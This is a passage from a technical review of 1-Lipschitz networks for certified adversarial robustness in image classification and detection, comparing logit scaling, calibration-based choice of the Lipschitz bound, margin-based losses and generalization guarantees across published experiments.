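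The network with L = 128 certifies only 0.8% of the images, but it withstands AutoAttack on 32.8% of them at a radius of 0.5, which is 3.5 times the radius used for certification. An unconstrained network with standard training has 93.0% clean accuracy and withstands the attack on 0.3% of the images, so even a loose constraint leaves a lot of measured robustness. Adversarial training does better, with 87.0% clean accuracy and 61.9% under attack, but it gives no certificate.

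### The same control in object detection

Lébé, Prudent and colleagues (2026), in *LipSSD*, tested the scale on object detection, where a network finds objects in an image and draws a box around each one. They put a Lipschitz constraint on most layers of SSD, a detector that predicts classes and boxes in a single pass. They left the layer that predicts box coordinates unconstrained because they considered it an open question how well Lipschitz networks can do regression.

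Their classification loss is (1/τ)·CE(τf), where CE is cross-entropy and τ is the logit scale. Dividing by τ cancels the factor of τ in the gradient, so τ changes only how the gradient is distributed. They trained several detectors with different values of τ on Pascal VOC, a collection of photographs with 20 kinds of objects. Detectors trained with lower values were less accurate on clean images but more robust to an attack that makes objects disappear from the output.

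The same trade-off appeared under an attack on the predicted boxes, although τ affects only the classification loss. Lébé and colleagues suggest that the scale changes the features the shared layers learn. This agrees with the gradient account, since the classification loss also determines which images most influence the shared layers.

They compared standard SSD with two constrained versions. LipSSD has the tighter constraint, and SLipSSD loosens the bound by multiplying the convolution outputs by a factor. The scores below are mAP@50, a measure of detection accuracy from 0 to 100 that counts a box as correct if it overlaps the true box by at least 50%. The attacked columns give the lowest and highest scores over six attacks.

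| Dataset and attack radius | Detector | Clean | Attacked, lowest | Attacked, highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pascal VOC, 3.0 | SSD | 78.7 | 0.0 | 2.6 |
| | SLipSSD | 65.1 | 7.0 | 40.0 |
| | LipSSD | 56.6 | 16.6 | 52.0 |
| KITTI, 1.0 | SSD | 79.8 | 20.9 | 34.8 |
| | SLipSSD | 80.0 | 53.8 | 76.3 |
| | LipSSD | 76.8 | 65.3 | 76.4 |

On Pascal VOC, the constraint costs 14 to 22 points of clean accuracy. On KITTI, a set of street scenes with three kinds of objects, SLipSSD loses nothing and LipSSD loses 3 points. LARD, which consists of runway images from flight simulators, gave a similar result, with clean scores of 95.1 for SSD, 95.4 for SLipSSD and 94.8 for LipSSD. Lébé and colleagues suggest that robustness is harder to achieve on Pascal VOC and that larger networks or pretrained layers might help. (The constraint prevented them from starting with ordinary pretrained weights.)

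The radii aren't comparable between datasets because the images differ in size. Each KITTI image has about 3.1 million input values, so a perturbation of radius 1 changes each value by about 0.14 brightness steps on average. On the smaller Pascal VOC images, a perturbation of radius 3 changes each value by about 1.5 steps.

The KITTI results also show that the best setting depends on the size of the attack. At a radius of 1, SLipSSD scored slightly higher than LipSSD under the attack that makes objects disappear, 76.3 against 75.9. At a radius of 3, LipSSD scored higher under every attack, including this one, where it scored 64.9 against 43.2. As on CIFAR-10, a tighter constraint works better against larger perturbations.

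All these results come from attacks, and the detectors have no certificates, so a stronger attack could lower the scores. Béthune and colleagues' figures show how far accuracy under attack can differ from certified accuracy.

### Choosing L by calibration

A user who accepts the trade-off still has to choose L. Chiron and colleagues propose choosing the value at which the network's confidence matches its accuracy. Their method, LiST, finds this value during training:

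1. Train for one epoch on 90% of the training images with the current L.
2. On the other 10%, find the number T* for which dividing all logits by T* gives the lowest cross-entropy. A T* above 1 means that the network is overconfident, and a T* below 1 means that it is underconfident.
3. Replace L with L/T* and continue with the next epoch.

For instance, if L is 10 and T* is 0.8, the next L is 12.5. When T* settles at 1, L stops changing. The method then fixes L and trains for another 100 epochs on all the images, including the 10% it had held back.

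Temperature scaling, which divides the logits by T* after training, is a standard way to repair calibration. Like any such rescaling, it does not change the certified radii. Changing L during training does change them, because the network learns a different function.

Multiplying the logits of the trained L = 1 network by about 1.85 calibrates it, but among networks trained with different bounds, the best calibrated had L ≈ 32. A network trained with L = 1.85 would be more accurate than the L = 1 network, so it would need higher confidence, and therefore a still larger L, to be calibrated. LiST repeats this correction until accuracy and confidence match.

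In practice, L first increases quickly because an untrained network is underconfident. Once the network has learned useful features, it becomes overconfident and L slowly decreases. Chiron and colleagues started from L = 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10 and report that the final values of L on CIFAR-10 differed by less than 3%.

They also prove that a calibrated L exists. The proof assumes that T* is below 1 for a very small L and above 1 for a very large L, and that the trained network changes continuously with L. T* must then equal 1 for some L in between. Neural network training doesn't guarantee this continuity, and the proof doesn't show that only one such L exists.

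With no loss offset, LiST reached 86.6% clean accuracy and 34.5% certified accuracy at 36/255, averaged over three runs. Its average calibration error, which counts overconfidence and underconfidence alike, was 0.8 points, compared with 1.6 for the network with L fixed at 32 and 4.7 for the standard unconstrained network. Adding the held-back images to the final training phase raised clean accuracy only slightly, from 86.87% to 86.89% on CIFAR-10 and from 42.2% to 42.8% on Tiny-ImageNet, a harder set of small photographs.

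### Two certified accuracies for the same setting

Chiron and colleagues report two very different certified accuracies for LiST on CIFAR-10. Their main comparison gives 34.5%, with a standard deviation of 1.8 points. Their tests of dataset size and of the final training phase give 25.8% for the full dataset. They give the same L*, 34.66, for both and don't explain the difference, which is about five standard deviations. The final training phase can't be the cause, because certified accuracy was 25.4% before it and 25.8% after.

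Interpolating between the results for the networks with fixed L = 16 and L = 32 gives a rough check. A certified accuracy of 34.5% corresponds to L ≈ 27, and the accuracy under AutoAttack (43.3%) and signed calibration error (−0.15 points) from the same comparison both correspond to L ≈ 25. The second set of results fits a larger L, about 34 for its 41.5% accuracy under AutoAttack and about 36 for its clean accuracy.

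The simplest explanation is that 34.66 describes only the second set of networks and the runs in the main comparison settled at a lower L. The final L would then vary between experiments by more than the reported 3%. The interpolation can't confirm this, because a network trained with a changing L may differ from one trained with a fixed L. Until someone resolves the discrepancy, the certified accuracy of LiST without an offset is uncertain by about 9 points.

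### Is calibration a good reason to choose L?

Chiron and colleagues argue that calibration marks a natural balance between underfitting and instability. Choosing L by calibration replaces a search over many values with a single run, and it would have ruled out L = 1, where the network's confidence is 23 points below its accuracy. It also gives reliable confidence scores without a separate correction.

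However, temperature scaling can calibrate a network trained at any L. The network with L = 4 is underconfident by 13.5 points, but it certifies 62.1% of the images, and fitting one number on held-out images should remove most of the mismatch. Chiron and colleagues compared all the networks without this correction, so their results don't show that LiST is better than a fixed L followed by temperature scaling. Temperature scaling does need held-out images, but returning such images to training improved LiST's clean accuracy by at most about half a point.

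The calibrated L also depends on the amount of training data, in a way that can work against robustness. Chiron and colleagues ran LiST on parts of CIFAR-10:

| Training images | Final L | Clean | Certified at 36/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 34.7 | 86.9% | 25.8% |
| 25,000 | 27.1 | 83.7% | 30.1% |
| 10,000 | 15.7 | 77.4% | 37.6% |
| 5,000 | 12.9 | 71.7% | 37.4% |
| 1,000 | 5.2 | 52.5% | 30.1% |

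The method's certified accuracy is 12 points lower with 50,000 images than with 10,000. At a fixed L, more data probably wouldn't make the network less robust. Here it raises the calibrated L, which lowers certified accuracy by more than the extra data raises it. Chiron and colleagues attribute the lower L on small datasets to a simpler task. Overfitting is another possible reason. A network trained on few images is less accurate on held-out images than on its training images, so it becomes overconfident on the held-out images at a lower L.

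Calibration on ordinary test images is also a poor guide to confidence under attack. With L = 34.66, a perturbation of size 36/255 can change the difference between two logits by up to √2 · 34.66 · 0.141 ≈ 6.9. This can change the odds between the two classes by a factor of about 1,000, which is enough to reduce a confidence of 99.9% to about 50%.

A better basis for choosing L is the size of the perturbations the network has to withstand, since the best scale in Béthune and colleagues' results fell as the radius grew. Chiron and colleagues acknowledge that their calibrated point doesn't necessarily maximize certified robustness, and suggest using the loss offset for that purpose. With an offset of 3, LiST's clean accuracy fell from 86.6% to 76.9% and its certified accuracy rose from 34.5% to 63.1%. Its calibration error stayed at about 1 point, so calibration isn't a basis for choosing between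 the two versions. The fixed L = 4 network had similar accuracy without an offset, at 78.2% clean and 62.1% certified.

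## Loss functions that ask for a margin

Raising the logit scale makes training concentrate on hard images, but each image then has little effect on training once the network classifies it correctly by a small margin. Most researchers who train 1-Lipschitz networks therefore change the form of the loss so that they can choose the margin separately from the scale.

### The pull on an image at three margins

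Take a classifier with ten classes and an image whose nine wrong classes all have the same logit. The true logit exceeds them by a margin M. Apart from a common factor of s, cross-entropy pulls the true logit upward with strength

1 − p = 9·exp(−sM) / (1 + 9·exp(−sM))

where p is the true class's probability. A loss offset m replaces M with M − m in this formula. The table gives the pull on the decision boundary (M = 0), at a certified radius of 36/255 (M = 0.2) and at a radius of 0.71 (M = 1).

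| Loss | M = 0 | M = 0.2 | M = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, s = 1 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.77 |
| Cross-entropy, s = 1, offset 0.2 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Cross-entropy, s = 20 | 0.90 | 0.14 | about 0 |
| Cross-entropy, s = 20, offset 0.2 | about 1.00 | 0.90 | about 0 |
| Hinge, threshold 0.2 | 1 | 0 (1 just below) | 0 |

At s = 1, an image that just meets the field's benchmark radius of 36/255 gets 98% of the pull of an image on the boundary. At s = 20, the pull falls sharply over the range of margins that the benchmark measures. Adding an offset of 0.2 at s = 20 shifts the curve to the right, so an image at radius 36/255 gets the pull that an image on the boundary gets without the offset. Beyond that radius the pull falls quickly, reaching 0.14 at M = 0.4.

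An offset alone is as blunt as a scale alone. At s = 1, the pull varies so slowly with the margin that the offset of 0.2 changes it by only 0.02 or 0.03.

The offset also changes what the training loss means. An image whose margin equals the offset has a cross-entropy of ln 10 = 2.30, the same as uniform guessing. A network trained this way could certify every training image at 36/255 and still have a loss that looks like a failure to learn. Comparing training losses between recipes with different offsets therefore can't show which network underfits more.

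### Hinge losses

The simplest loss with a target margin is the hinge,

max(0, m − M), with m = √2 Lε

where ε is the radius to certify. Brau and colleagues derive it from the definition of certified accuracy. The threshold m is the only tuning parameter. Below the threshold every image gets the same pull, whether the network has nearly certified it or misclassifies it badly. The gradient also reaches only two logits, the true one and its largest rival.

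If the hinge threshold m is so high that hardly any image reaches it, the loss is almost never clipped at zero, and its average is about m minus the average margin. Since m is constant, training then in effect maximizes the average margin, the same objective that cross-entropy approaches at very small scales.

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2022) found a case of this in *Boosting the Certified Robustness of L-infinity Distance Nets*. Each neuron in their networks computes ‖x − w‖∞ + b, where ‖·‖∞ is the largest absolute entry of a vector. The networks are 1-Lipschitz when distance is measured with this norm, and their certified radius is half the margin. Certifying a radius of 8/255 therefore takes a margin of 16/255, but the original training method for these networks used a hinge threshold of 80/255. Only 1.62% of CIFAR-10's training images reached that threshold, and the share was still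 below 2.5% after 4,000 epochs.

Lowering the threshold made matters worse because of how the network was trained. The largest-entry function gives sparse gradients, so training started with a smoother norm and gradually sharpened it. The smooth version had a Lipschitz bound as high as 568, so an image could pass a small threshold while still very close to the boundary. Later training seldom corrected this.

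A lack of expressive power doesn't explain these failures. Zhang and colleagues prove that a two-layer network of this type, with one hidden neuron per training image, can certify the whole training set at any radius up to half the smallest distance between images with different labels. For CIFAR-10, that half-distance is 0.106, more than three times 8/255. (Their real networks had 5,120 neurons per layer, far fewer than the proof uses for 50,000 images.)

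They replaced the hinge with

λ · CE(s·F, y) + min(max(0, 1 − M/θ), 1)

where CE is cross-entropy, s is a learned logit scale and θ is the new threshold. The cross-entropy term enlarges margins early in training, when the Lipschitz bound is still loose, and λ shrinks toward zero as the bound tightens. The second term is a hinge that stops growing once an image is misclassified, so late in training it ignores images that the network has little chance of certifying.

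With the same architecture, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 rose from 33.30% to 40.06%, while clean accuracy fell from 56.80% to 54.30%. At 16/255, certified accuracy rose from 19.28% to 29.04%. The best certified accuracy on the training images rose by about 10 points, so the old loss had caused a good part of the underfitting. Zhang and colleagues also dropped a special weight decay and a warm-up schedule, so the loss may not account for the entire gain.

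The hinge-Kantorovich–Rubinstein (HKR) loss combines the two objectives deliberately. In the two-class case it is

−y·f + α · max(0, m − y·f)

The first term rewards the average margin, and the second penalizes images whose margin is below m. The gradient with respect to an image's margin has magnitude 1 + α below m and 1 above it, so every image continues to influence training. With a large α, HKR behaves almost like a plain hinge loss. HKR gave the larger certified radii in Béthune and colleagues' random-label experiment.

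### Offsets inside the cross-entropy

Tsuzuku and colleagues' Lipschitz-margin training adds √2 Lc to every logit except the true one and then applies cross-entropy, where L is the network's Lipschitz bound and c is the radius to certify. Subtracting √2 Lc from the true logit gives the same loss. Because the offset is proportional to L, the loss also works for networks whose Lipschitz bound can change during training. If such a network doubled all its logits, its margins would double, but so would L and the offset, and any image whose margin was smaller than the offset would still fall short.

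In a 1-Lipschitz network the offset is a constant, and Prach and Lampert's loss is the same idea with a temperature:

t · CE((F − m·e_y)/t, y)

Here e_y is the vector with a 1 for the true class and 0 elsewhere. The offset m sets the margin at which the gradient begins to fade, and the temperature t sets how gradually it fades. According to Brau and colleagues, a typical offset is √2 Lε, and a higher temperature improves robust accuracy at large radii but lowers clean accuracy.

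Losch, Stutz and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robust Models with Slack Control and Large Lipschitz Constants*, tie the scale to the offset. In their calibrated loss for two classes, the image's loss is

log(1 + exp(−(y·f/K − ε)/σ)), with σ = ε / ln((1 − p)/p)

where K is the network's Lipschitz bound, ε is the target radius and p is now a number that the user chooses. Dividing f by K gives a 1-Lipschitz function, so the loss amounts to cross-entropy with an offset of ε and a logit scale of 1/σ. With ε = 0.15 and p = 0.001, the scale is 46.

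The parameter p is the probability that the loss assigns to the true class of an image exactly on the decision boundary. Such an image has a loss of 6.9 at p = 0.001 and 2.3 at p = 0.1. Losch and colleagues call p the slack, since a larger value reduces the penalty for leaving some images inside the margin. They trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with values of p from 0.01 to 0.8. They used the multi-class version of the loss, as the two-class version requires p to be below one half. Clean accuracy fell from 80% to 68% over this range, and certified accuracy peaked at 61.9% for p = 0.4.

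The phrase "large Lipschitz constants" in the paper's title can mislead, because the size of the network's Lipschitz bound by itself neither helps nor hurts. One of the paper's CIFAR-10 networks had a bound of about 709, but the loss divides by that bound. What matters is the Lipschitz constant of the network and loss together, which equals 1/σ in the two-class case. In the terms used here, the paper argues for a higher logit scale combined with an offset.

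### An extra class for uncertified images

Leino, Wang and Fredrikson's GloRo, introduced in 2021, turns certification into classification. It adds one more class, written ⊥, whose logit is

F_⊥ = (largest rival logit) + √2 Lε

and trains the network with ordinary cross-entropy on the enlarged set of classes. A prediction is certified at ε exactly when ⊥ does not win. For logits of 0.9, 0.5 and −0.2 with L = 1, the extra logit is 0.70 at a radius of 36/255, so the prediction is certified. At 108/255 it is 1.10, and ⊥ wins.

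The user sets only ε. At a logit scale of s = 1, this loss again distinguishes poorly between small and large margins. In the example with nine equal rivals, the extra class adds a tenth rival whose logit is 0.2 higher than the others, and the pulls at the three margins are 0.91, 0.89 and 0.79. At s = 20 they would be 0.98, 0.54 and about 0.

GloRo networks don't have a fixed L, so training can change the effective scale by changing L. Losch and colleagues argue that in practice training keeps L too small. They trained seven-layer networks on two interleaved half-moons of points in a plane, with a known gap of 0.3 between the classes. When the margin was set to the true gap, the GloRo network failed to certify some points, and at larger margins its decision boundary became almost a straight line. The network trained with the calibrated loss and p = 10⁻¹² certified every point at the true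 gap.

EMMA (Efficient Margin Maximization) comes from the group behind LiResNet. It drops the extra class and adds offsets to the wrong classes' logits before the softmax. The offsets depend on each image's current runner-up, so the loss encourages a large radius mainly against the closest class. Its tuning parameter is a target radius, often larger than the radius researchers want to report.

### Rewarding the certificate directly

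Singla and colleagues added a separate reward for margin to the cross-entropy. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, write this certificate regularization (CR) as

CE − γ · max(M, 0)

where γ sets the strength of the reward. Every correctly classified image gets an additional pull of γ, however large its margin already is.

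Lai and colleagues object that the extra gradient switches on abruptly when an image becomes correctly classified, and that it grows without limit as the true class's probability p approaches 1, so confident images dominate the others. They are right about the abrupt switch, but the unlimited growth depends on plotting the gradient against p, because in a two-class problem a tiny change in p near 1 corresponds to a huge change in margin. With respect to the logits, which the network outputs, the extra gradient is constant at γ. Confident images can still dominate late in training, because their cross-entropy gradient fades while their CR gradient doesn't.

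*Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization*, by Fazlyab, Entesari and colleagues (2023), makes the reward depend on the radius. For correctly classified images, it adds λ·g(R) to a cross-entropy term, where g is any decreasing function and R is a smooth estimate of the certified radius:

R = −(1/t) · log Σ exp(−t·(F_y − F_i)/L_yi)

The sum runs over the wrong classes i, and L_yi bounds how fast the correct class's lead over class i can change. Every wrong class contributes to R, not just the one with the largest logit. R never exceeds the Lipschitz certificate and, with ten classes, falls below it by at most ln(9)/t, or about 0.02 for t = 100. If g is a straight line and all the L_yi are equal, the method is close to certificate regularization. If g flattens out, training gives more weight to images with small radii. Fazlyab and colleagues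 designed the method for networks whose Lipschitz bound they penalize but do not fix.

### Logit annealing

Lai and colleagues start from Prach and Lampert's loss and multiply it by a factor that shrinks as the image becomes more confident:

−T · (1 − p)^β · log p, with p computed from (F − ξ·e_y)/T

T is the temperature, ξ the offset and β the strength of the annealing. They tried four temperatures, six offsets and four values of β on a small network and settled on T = 0.75, ξ = 2 and β = 5. Differentiating the loss gives the pull on the true logit as

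(1 − p)^β · [(1 − p) + β·p·ln(1/p)]

The next table applies the three-margin test to settings from the literature, again with nine equal rivals.

| Loss | M = 0 | M = 0.2 | M = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, s = 1, with CR at γ = 0.5 | 0.90 (1.40 just above) | 1.38 | 1.27 |
| Prach and Lampert, s = 4, offset √2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Logit annealing, T = 0.75, ξ = 2, β = 5 | 1.13 | 1.16 | 1.28 |

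The annealed loss has a slightly larger gradient at a margin of 1 than on the boundary, although its name suggests the opposite. The annealing factor makes the gradient smaller than it would be without the factor only once p exceeds about 0.2. Because the offset is large, p reaches that value at a margin of 2.6 if all nine rivals are equal, or about 0.96 if one rival is close and the others are far behind. Lai and colleagues found no training image with a margin above 2.0. If their margins are the logit gaps that enter the loss, annealing at these settings reduces the gradient only for the images with the largest radii. If the code rescales the pixels first, the gaps in the loss are larger and the reduction starts at smaller radii.

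### Do large margins on some images cost the others?

The reason Lai and colleagues give for annealing is that 1-Lipschitz networks have limited capacity. If the network can't give every image a large margin, a loss that keeps enlarging the margins of easy images wastes capacity that harder images need. They support this with a theorem about the ramp loss, which is 1 for a misclassified image, 0 for one with a margin of at least τ, and falls linearly in between. With probability 1 − δ over n training images,

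training ramp loss ≥ P_e − 2R − 3·√(ln(1/δ)/2n)

P_e is the probability of an error on new images, and R is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well functions in a class can match random signs on the training images. A smaller R raises this lower limit on the training loss. They then bound R by (L/τ) times the average length of the inputs, so a small L is supposed to mean a small R.

The theorem can't carry this conclusion, for three reasons.

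- The inequality is a standard generalization bound with its terms rearranged. It relates a network's training loss to its own error on new images. If the error is low, the theorem permits a low training loss too.
- The bound on R is far too loose to use. CIFAR-10 images have a length of about 14 after subtracting the mean. With L = 1 and τ = 0.2, R could be as large as 70, although it can never exceed 1 for a loss between 0 and 1.
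- Béthune and colleagues' HKR network certified most of its randomly labelled training images at 36/255. Fitting random labels with a margin is close to what R measures, so at the benchmark radius R is probably high for networks of that size.

The limit on the sum of the certified radii of two images with different labels supports part of the claim. A large margin on one image can reduce the margin on a nearby image of another class, whatever the network's size. This effect is local, though, and doesn't imply a similar trade-off between distant images. A network can also lack capacity in the ordinary sense when data augmentation increases the number of images it has to fit, as in Prach and Lampert's experiments.

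The measurements in Lai and colleagues' paper suggest that the drawback is small. On CIFAR-100, the median certified radius was 0.258 with plain cross-entropy, 0.275 with CR added and 0.284 with logit annealing. The variances of the radii were 0.073, 0.100 and 0.080, respectively. Annealing therefore raised the median more than CR did and increased the variance less. This fits the paper's account, but annealing and CR also differ in temperature and offset.

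Their test of β isolates the annealing better. It used a ten-layer network on CIFAR-100:

| β | Clean | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.63% | 35.48% | 17.19% |
| 3 | 48.57% | 35.68% | 16.66% |
| 5 | 49.09% | 35.58% | 16.38% |
| 7 | 49.02% | 35.72% | 16.05% |

As expected, stronger annealing lowered certified accuracy at the largest radius by 1.1 points, but it raised certified accuracy at 36/255 by 0.2 points and clean accuracy by 0.4. If easy images had been using capacity that other images badly needed, freeing it should have produced larger gains. The table has no row for β = 0, which would be Prach and Lampert's loss with the new temperature and offset, so it doesn't show the annealing factor's total effect.

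### Changing the loss and keeping the architecture

The most useful evidence comes from experiments that change only a network's loss. Losch and colleagues did this for several published architectures, tuning ε and p so that clean accuracy at least roughly matched the original. This makes the certified accuracies easier to compare. Each cell gives the result, in percent, before and after the switch to the calibrated loss.

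| Network and data | Clean | 36/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4C3F, CIFAR-10 (was GloRo) | 77.4 → 77.6 | 59.6 → 61.4 | 24.8 → 29.1 |
| CPL-XL, CIFAR-10 | 78.5 → 78.8 | 64.4 → 65.9 | 33.0 → 38.1 |
| SLL-XL, CIFAR-10 | 73.3 → 73.0 | 65.8 → 65.5 | 51.3 → 51.0 |
| CPL-XL, CIFAR-100 | 47.8 → 47.9 | 33.4 → 36.3 | 12.6 → 21.5 |
| LipConv-20, Tiny-ImageNet | 31.7 → 32.6 | 21.0 → 26.0 | 7.5 → 15.5 |

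4C3F is a small network with four convolutions. CPL-XL has 85 Convex Potential Layers or similar. SLL-XL is a related network that uses AOL's rescaling, and LipConv-20 is a 20-layer orthogonal network.

The gains are largest at the largest radius and disappear for SLL-XL. That network already used Prach and Lampert's loss, which has an offset and a higher scale. Losch and colleagues write that this loss has similar properties to theirs when L = 1. CPL-XL had effectively used a logit scale of 1. Judging by the Lipschitz constants in the paper, the calibrated loss raised the scale to about 8. Most of the new loss's benefit therefore seems to come from a sensible combination of scale and offset, which other losses can also provide.

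Lai and colleagues compared losses on a ten-layer convolutional network made of their own orthogonal layers, called block reflector layers. They also tested the logit annealing loss on BRONet, a much larger network whose training already included EMMA.

| Network and data | Loss | Clean | 36/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten layers, CIFAR-10 | Cross-entropy | 77.5% | 62.1% | 29.2% |
| | Logit annealing | 76.9% | 63.4% | 32.6% |
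| Ten layers, CIFAR-100 | Cross-entropy | 48.5% | 34.1% | 14.4% |
| | Cross-entropy + CR | 48.4% | 34.7% | 15.4% |
| | Logit annealing | 48.6% | 35.4% | 16.1% |
| Ten layers, Tiny-ImageNet | Cross-entropy | 38.0% | 26.3% | 10.3% |
| | Cross-entropy + CR | 38.5% | 27.1% | 11.7% |
| | Logit annealing | 39.4% | 28.1% | 11.6% |
| BRONet-L, CIFAR-10 | Without annealing | 81.0% | 70.2% | 43.0% |
| | With annealing | 81.6% | 70.6% | 42.5% |
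| BRONet, ImageNet | Without annealing | 48.8% | 36.4% | 17.5% |
| | With annealing | 49.3% | 37.6% | 19.6% |

On the ten-layer network, CR improved on plain cross-entropy at 36/255 by roughly half as much as annealing did. On CIFAR-10 the annealed loss lowered clean accuracy by 0.6 points, so its gains may only reflect the usual trade-off between accuracy and robustness. On Tiny-ImageNet it improved every figure over plain cross-entropy, which a change of scale would not ordinarily do unless the old scale had been too low.

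The smaller version of BRONet had the opposite trade-off. On CIFAR-10, annealing raised its clean accuracy by 0.7 points and its certified accuracy at 36/255 by 0.8 points, but lowered its certified accuracy at 108/255 by 2 points. A paper that reported certified accuracy only at the benchmark radius, 36/255, would not show this drop.

Lai and colleagues take the larger gains on harder datasets as a sign that annealing helps when capacity is scarce. The ImageNet gains are consistent with this, but the pattern could also arise because their settings suit some datasets better than others. They tuned the new loss on a small CIFAR-100 network and kept its settings almost everywhere, and they used a smaller EMMA target on ImageNet (72/255 instead of 108/255).

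### How much of the progress comes from the loss

At 36/255, replacing a poorly scaled loss with a well-scaled one that has an offset usually adds one to three points, and up to five in the Tiny-ImageNet experiment. Once a network has such a loss, further refinements add less than a point on CIFAR-10 and one to two on ImageNet. In Lai and colleagues' comparison for CIFAR-10 without generated images, results rise from 61.4% for a 2021 network to 70.6% for BRONet-L with annealing. Changing only the loss of a 2021 LipConv-20 network raised its result from 62.6% to 64.2%, so a better loss would have produced perhaps a fifth of that gain.

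At 108/255 the loss matters much more. The calibrated loss raised CPL-XL from 33.0% to 38.1% on CIFAR-10, closing more than half of the gap to BRONet-L's 42.5%. So part of the older networks' weakness at large radii came from how they were trained.

Generated training images have a larger effect than the loss. In Lai and colleagues' tables, they add about eight points to LiResNet's certified accuracy at 36/255 on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. When Lai and colleagues fixed the loss and the generated data and swapped the type of convolutional layer, seven types landed between 76.4% and 78.3% on CIFAR-10, a spread similar to the effect of changing the loss. (Some of the layer types needed so much memory that they had to use fewer layers.)

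The loss contributed most on ImageNet. Lai and colleagues started from LiResNet, which has a certified accuracy of 35.3% at radius 36/255. Adding the annealing loss raised this to 36.6%, changing how the network shrinks the image raised it to 37.1%, and adding their orthogonal layers raised it to 37.6%. The loss accounts for 1.3 of the 2.3 points gained, although making the changes in a different order might have divided the gain differently.

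Differences of half a point between papers mean little. Losch and colleagues and Lai and colleagues both list the SLL-XL network on CIFAR-10 with a clean accuracy of 73.3%, but Losch and colleagues list its certified accuracy at 108/255 as 51.3%, while Lai and colleagues list it as 47.1%. This 4.2-point gap is larger than any gain from logit annealing in the table above.

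## Claims that 1-Lipschitz networks generalize unusually well

A well-chosen loss helps a network fit its training images, but its purpose is to classify images it has never seen. Béthune and colleagues argue that 1-Lipschitz networks have an advantage there, because they come with generalization guarantees that unconstrained networks lack. "Generalizing well" can mean three different things:

- The loss on new images is close to the training loss.
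- The accuracy on new images is close to the training accuracy.
- The accuracy on new images is high.

A small generalization gap doesn't imply high accuracy. A CIFAR-10 network whose logits are always zero has no gap in loss or accuracy, but it is right only about 10% of the time.

### A guarantee about the loss

The first guarantee, Proposition 4 in Béthune and colleagues' paper, has four premises:

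- All images come from a bounded set, as pixel values do.
- The training images are independent draws from the same distribution as the new images.
- The loss changes at a limited rate when the output changes. Cross-entropy at logit scale s changes by at most s per unit of output in the two-class case.
- The Lipschitz bound L stays fixed while the training set grows.

Under these premises, the lowest training loss an L-Lipschitz function can reach converges to the lowest loss such a function can reach on new images. Statisticians call this consistency.

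1. The best function can't have very large values, for the same reason that a best function exists at all. Only functions below a fixed size matter.
2. A finite collection of functions is enough to approximate all of these to any chosen precision, because none of them is steep.
3. By the law of large numbers, the average loss of each function in a finite collection converges to its expected loss. The largest gap over the whole class therefore shrinks to zero.

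The two-point floor on the loss helps to explain why this works. If the labels are random, no classifier can do better than guessing on new images, but a network can still reach a low training loss while the training images are far apart. At s = 10 and L = 1, the floor for two oppositely labelled images is 0.0067 at distance 1, 0.47 at distance 0.1 and 0.67 at distance 0.01. As more training images fill the space, they get closer together and the training loss has to rise towards ln 2 ≈ 0.69, which is also the loss of guessing on new images.

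Béthune and colleagues contrast this with unconstrained networks. Their Proposition 9 constructs a network with near-zero training loss and arbitrarily high loss on new data. The comparison is uneven because the unconstrained network can be as large as necessary, and they concede that the result no longer applies once the size of the architecture is limited. The construction also shows how far loss and accuracy can diverge. With n training points, the network can be wrong in only one of n + 1 equally likely regions, but it is so confident there that its expected loss has no upper limit.

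A small loss gap partly reflects the scale of the logits. At scale s, the two-class loss changes by at most sL per unit of distance between images, so dividing s by 10 divides the largest gap the constraint allows by 10. At a very low scale, every network has a loss close to ln 2 on every set of images. This is consistent with the data-fraction experiment, in which networks trained at low scales had small gaps and plateaued at low accuracy.

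### How many images the guarantee needs

The proposition gives no rate, so we can't tell from it how close the two losses are at 50,000 images. Von Luxburg and Bousquet studied classification with the whole class of Lipschitz functions in 2004. One example shows the difficulty in high dimensions.

Let g(x) be the distance from x to the nearest training image. This function is 1-Lipschitz and equals zero on every training image. The difference between its averages on training and new images therefore shrinks only as fast as the average distance from a new image to its nearest training image.

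Prach and Lampert found that on CIFAR-10 the distance to the nearest neighbour falls roughly in proportion to n^(−1/28), where n is the number of training images, as if the images filled a space of about 28 dimensions. They estimate that reducing this distance to about 1 would take at least 10³¹ images. By the same power law, the typical distance at 50,000 images is about 9. Doubling the training set reduces it by 2.4%, and halving the distance takes about 270 million (2²⁸) times as many images.

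A trained network could have a much smaller gap than this worst case. If it does, the reason lies in the architecture, the optimizer or the data, since the Lipschitz bound alone allows the large gap.

### Why the guarantee doesn't cover accuracy

Accuracy depends on the sign of the output, which can flip when the output changes by a tiny amount. Some 1-Lipschitz function can therefore fit any labels on any finite set of distinct training images, using small output values if necessary. So the class of 1-Lipschitz functions always contains some that have perfect training accuracy but do no better than guessing on new images. The network that Béthune and colleagues trained on random labels is a practical example.

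They acknowledge that the error rate isn't consistent and offer a second guarantee, Proposition 6, for classifiers that must reach a margin. For a single-output function f and a margin m, the classifier answers +1 if f(x) ≥ m, answers −1 if f(x) ≤ −m, and otherwise abstains. The guarantee concerns the VC dimension of these classifiers, the largest number of points that they can label in every possible way. If the VC dimension is finite, the classifiers are PAC learnable, meaning that with enough training examples, the chosen classifier is, with high probability, nearly as accurate as the best one in the class. The number of examples needed grows roughly in proportion to the VC dimension.

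The proof turns the question into one of packing.

1. If f is at least m at one point and at most −m at another, its values differ by at least 2m. The points must then be at least 2m apart.
2. If all the points in a set are at least 2m apart, a 1-Lipschitz function can take the value m or −m at each of them in any combination.
3. The VC dimension is therefore the largest number of points that fit into the input set at a spacing of 2m. This number is finite if the set is bounded.

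The result doesn't depend on the network's size. Béthune and colleagues conclude that a 1-Lipschitz network can be as large as one wants without risk of overfitting, provided the margin is appropriate.

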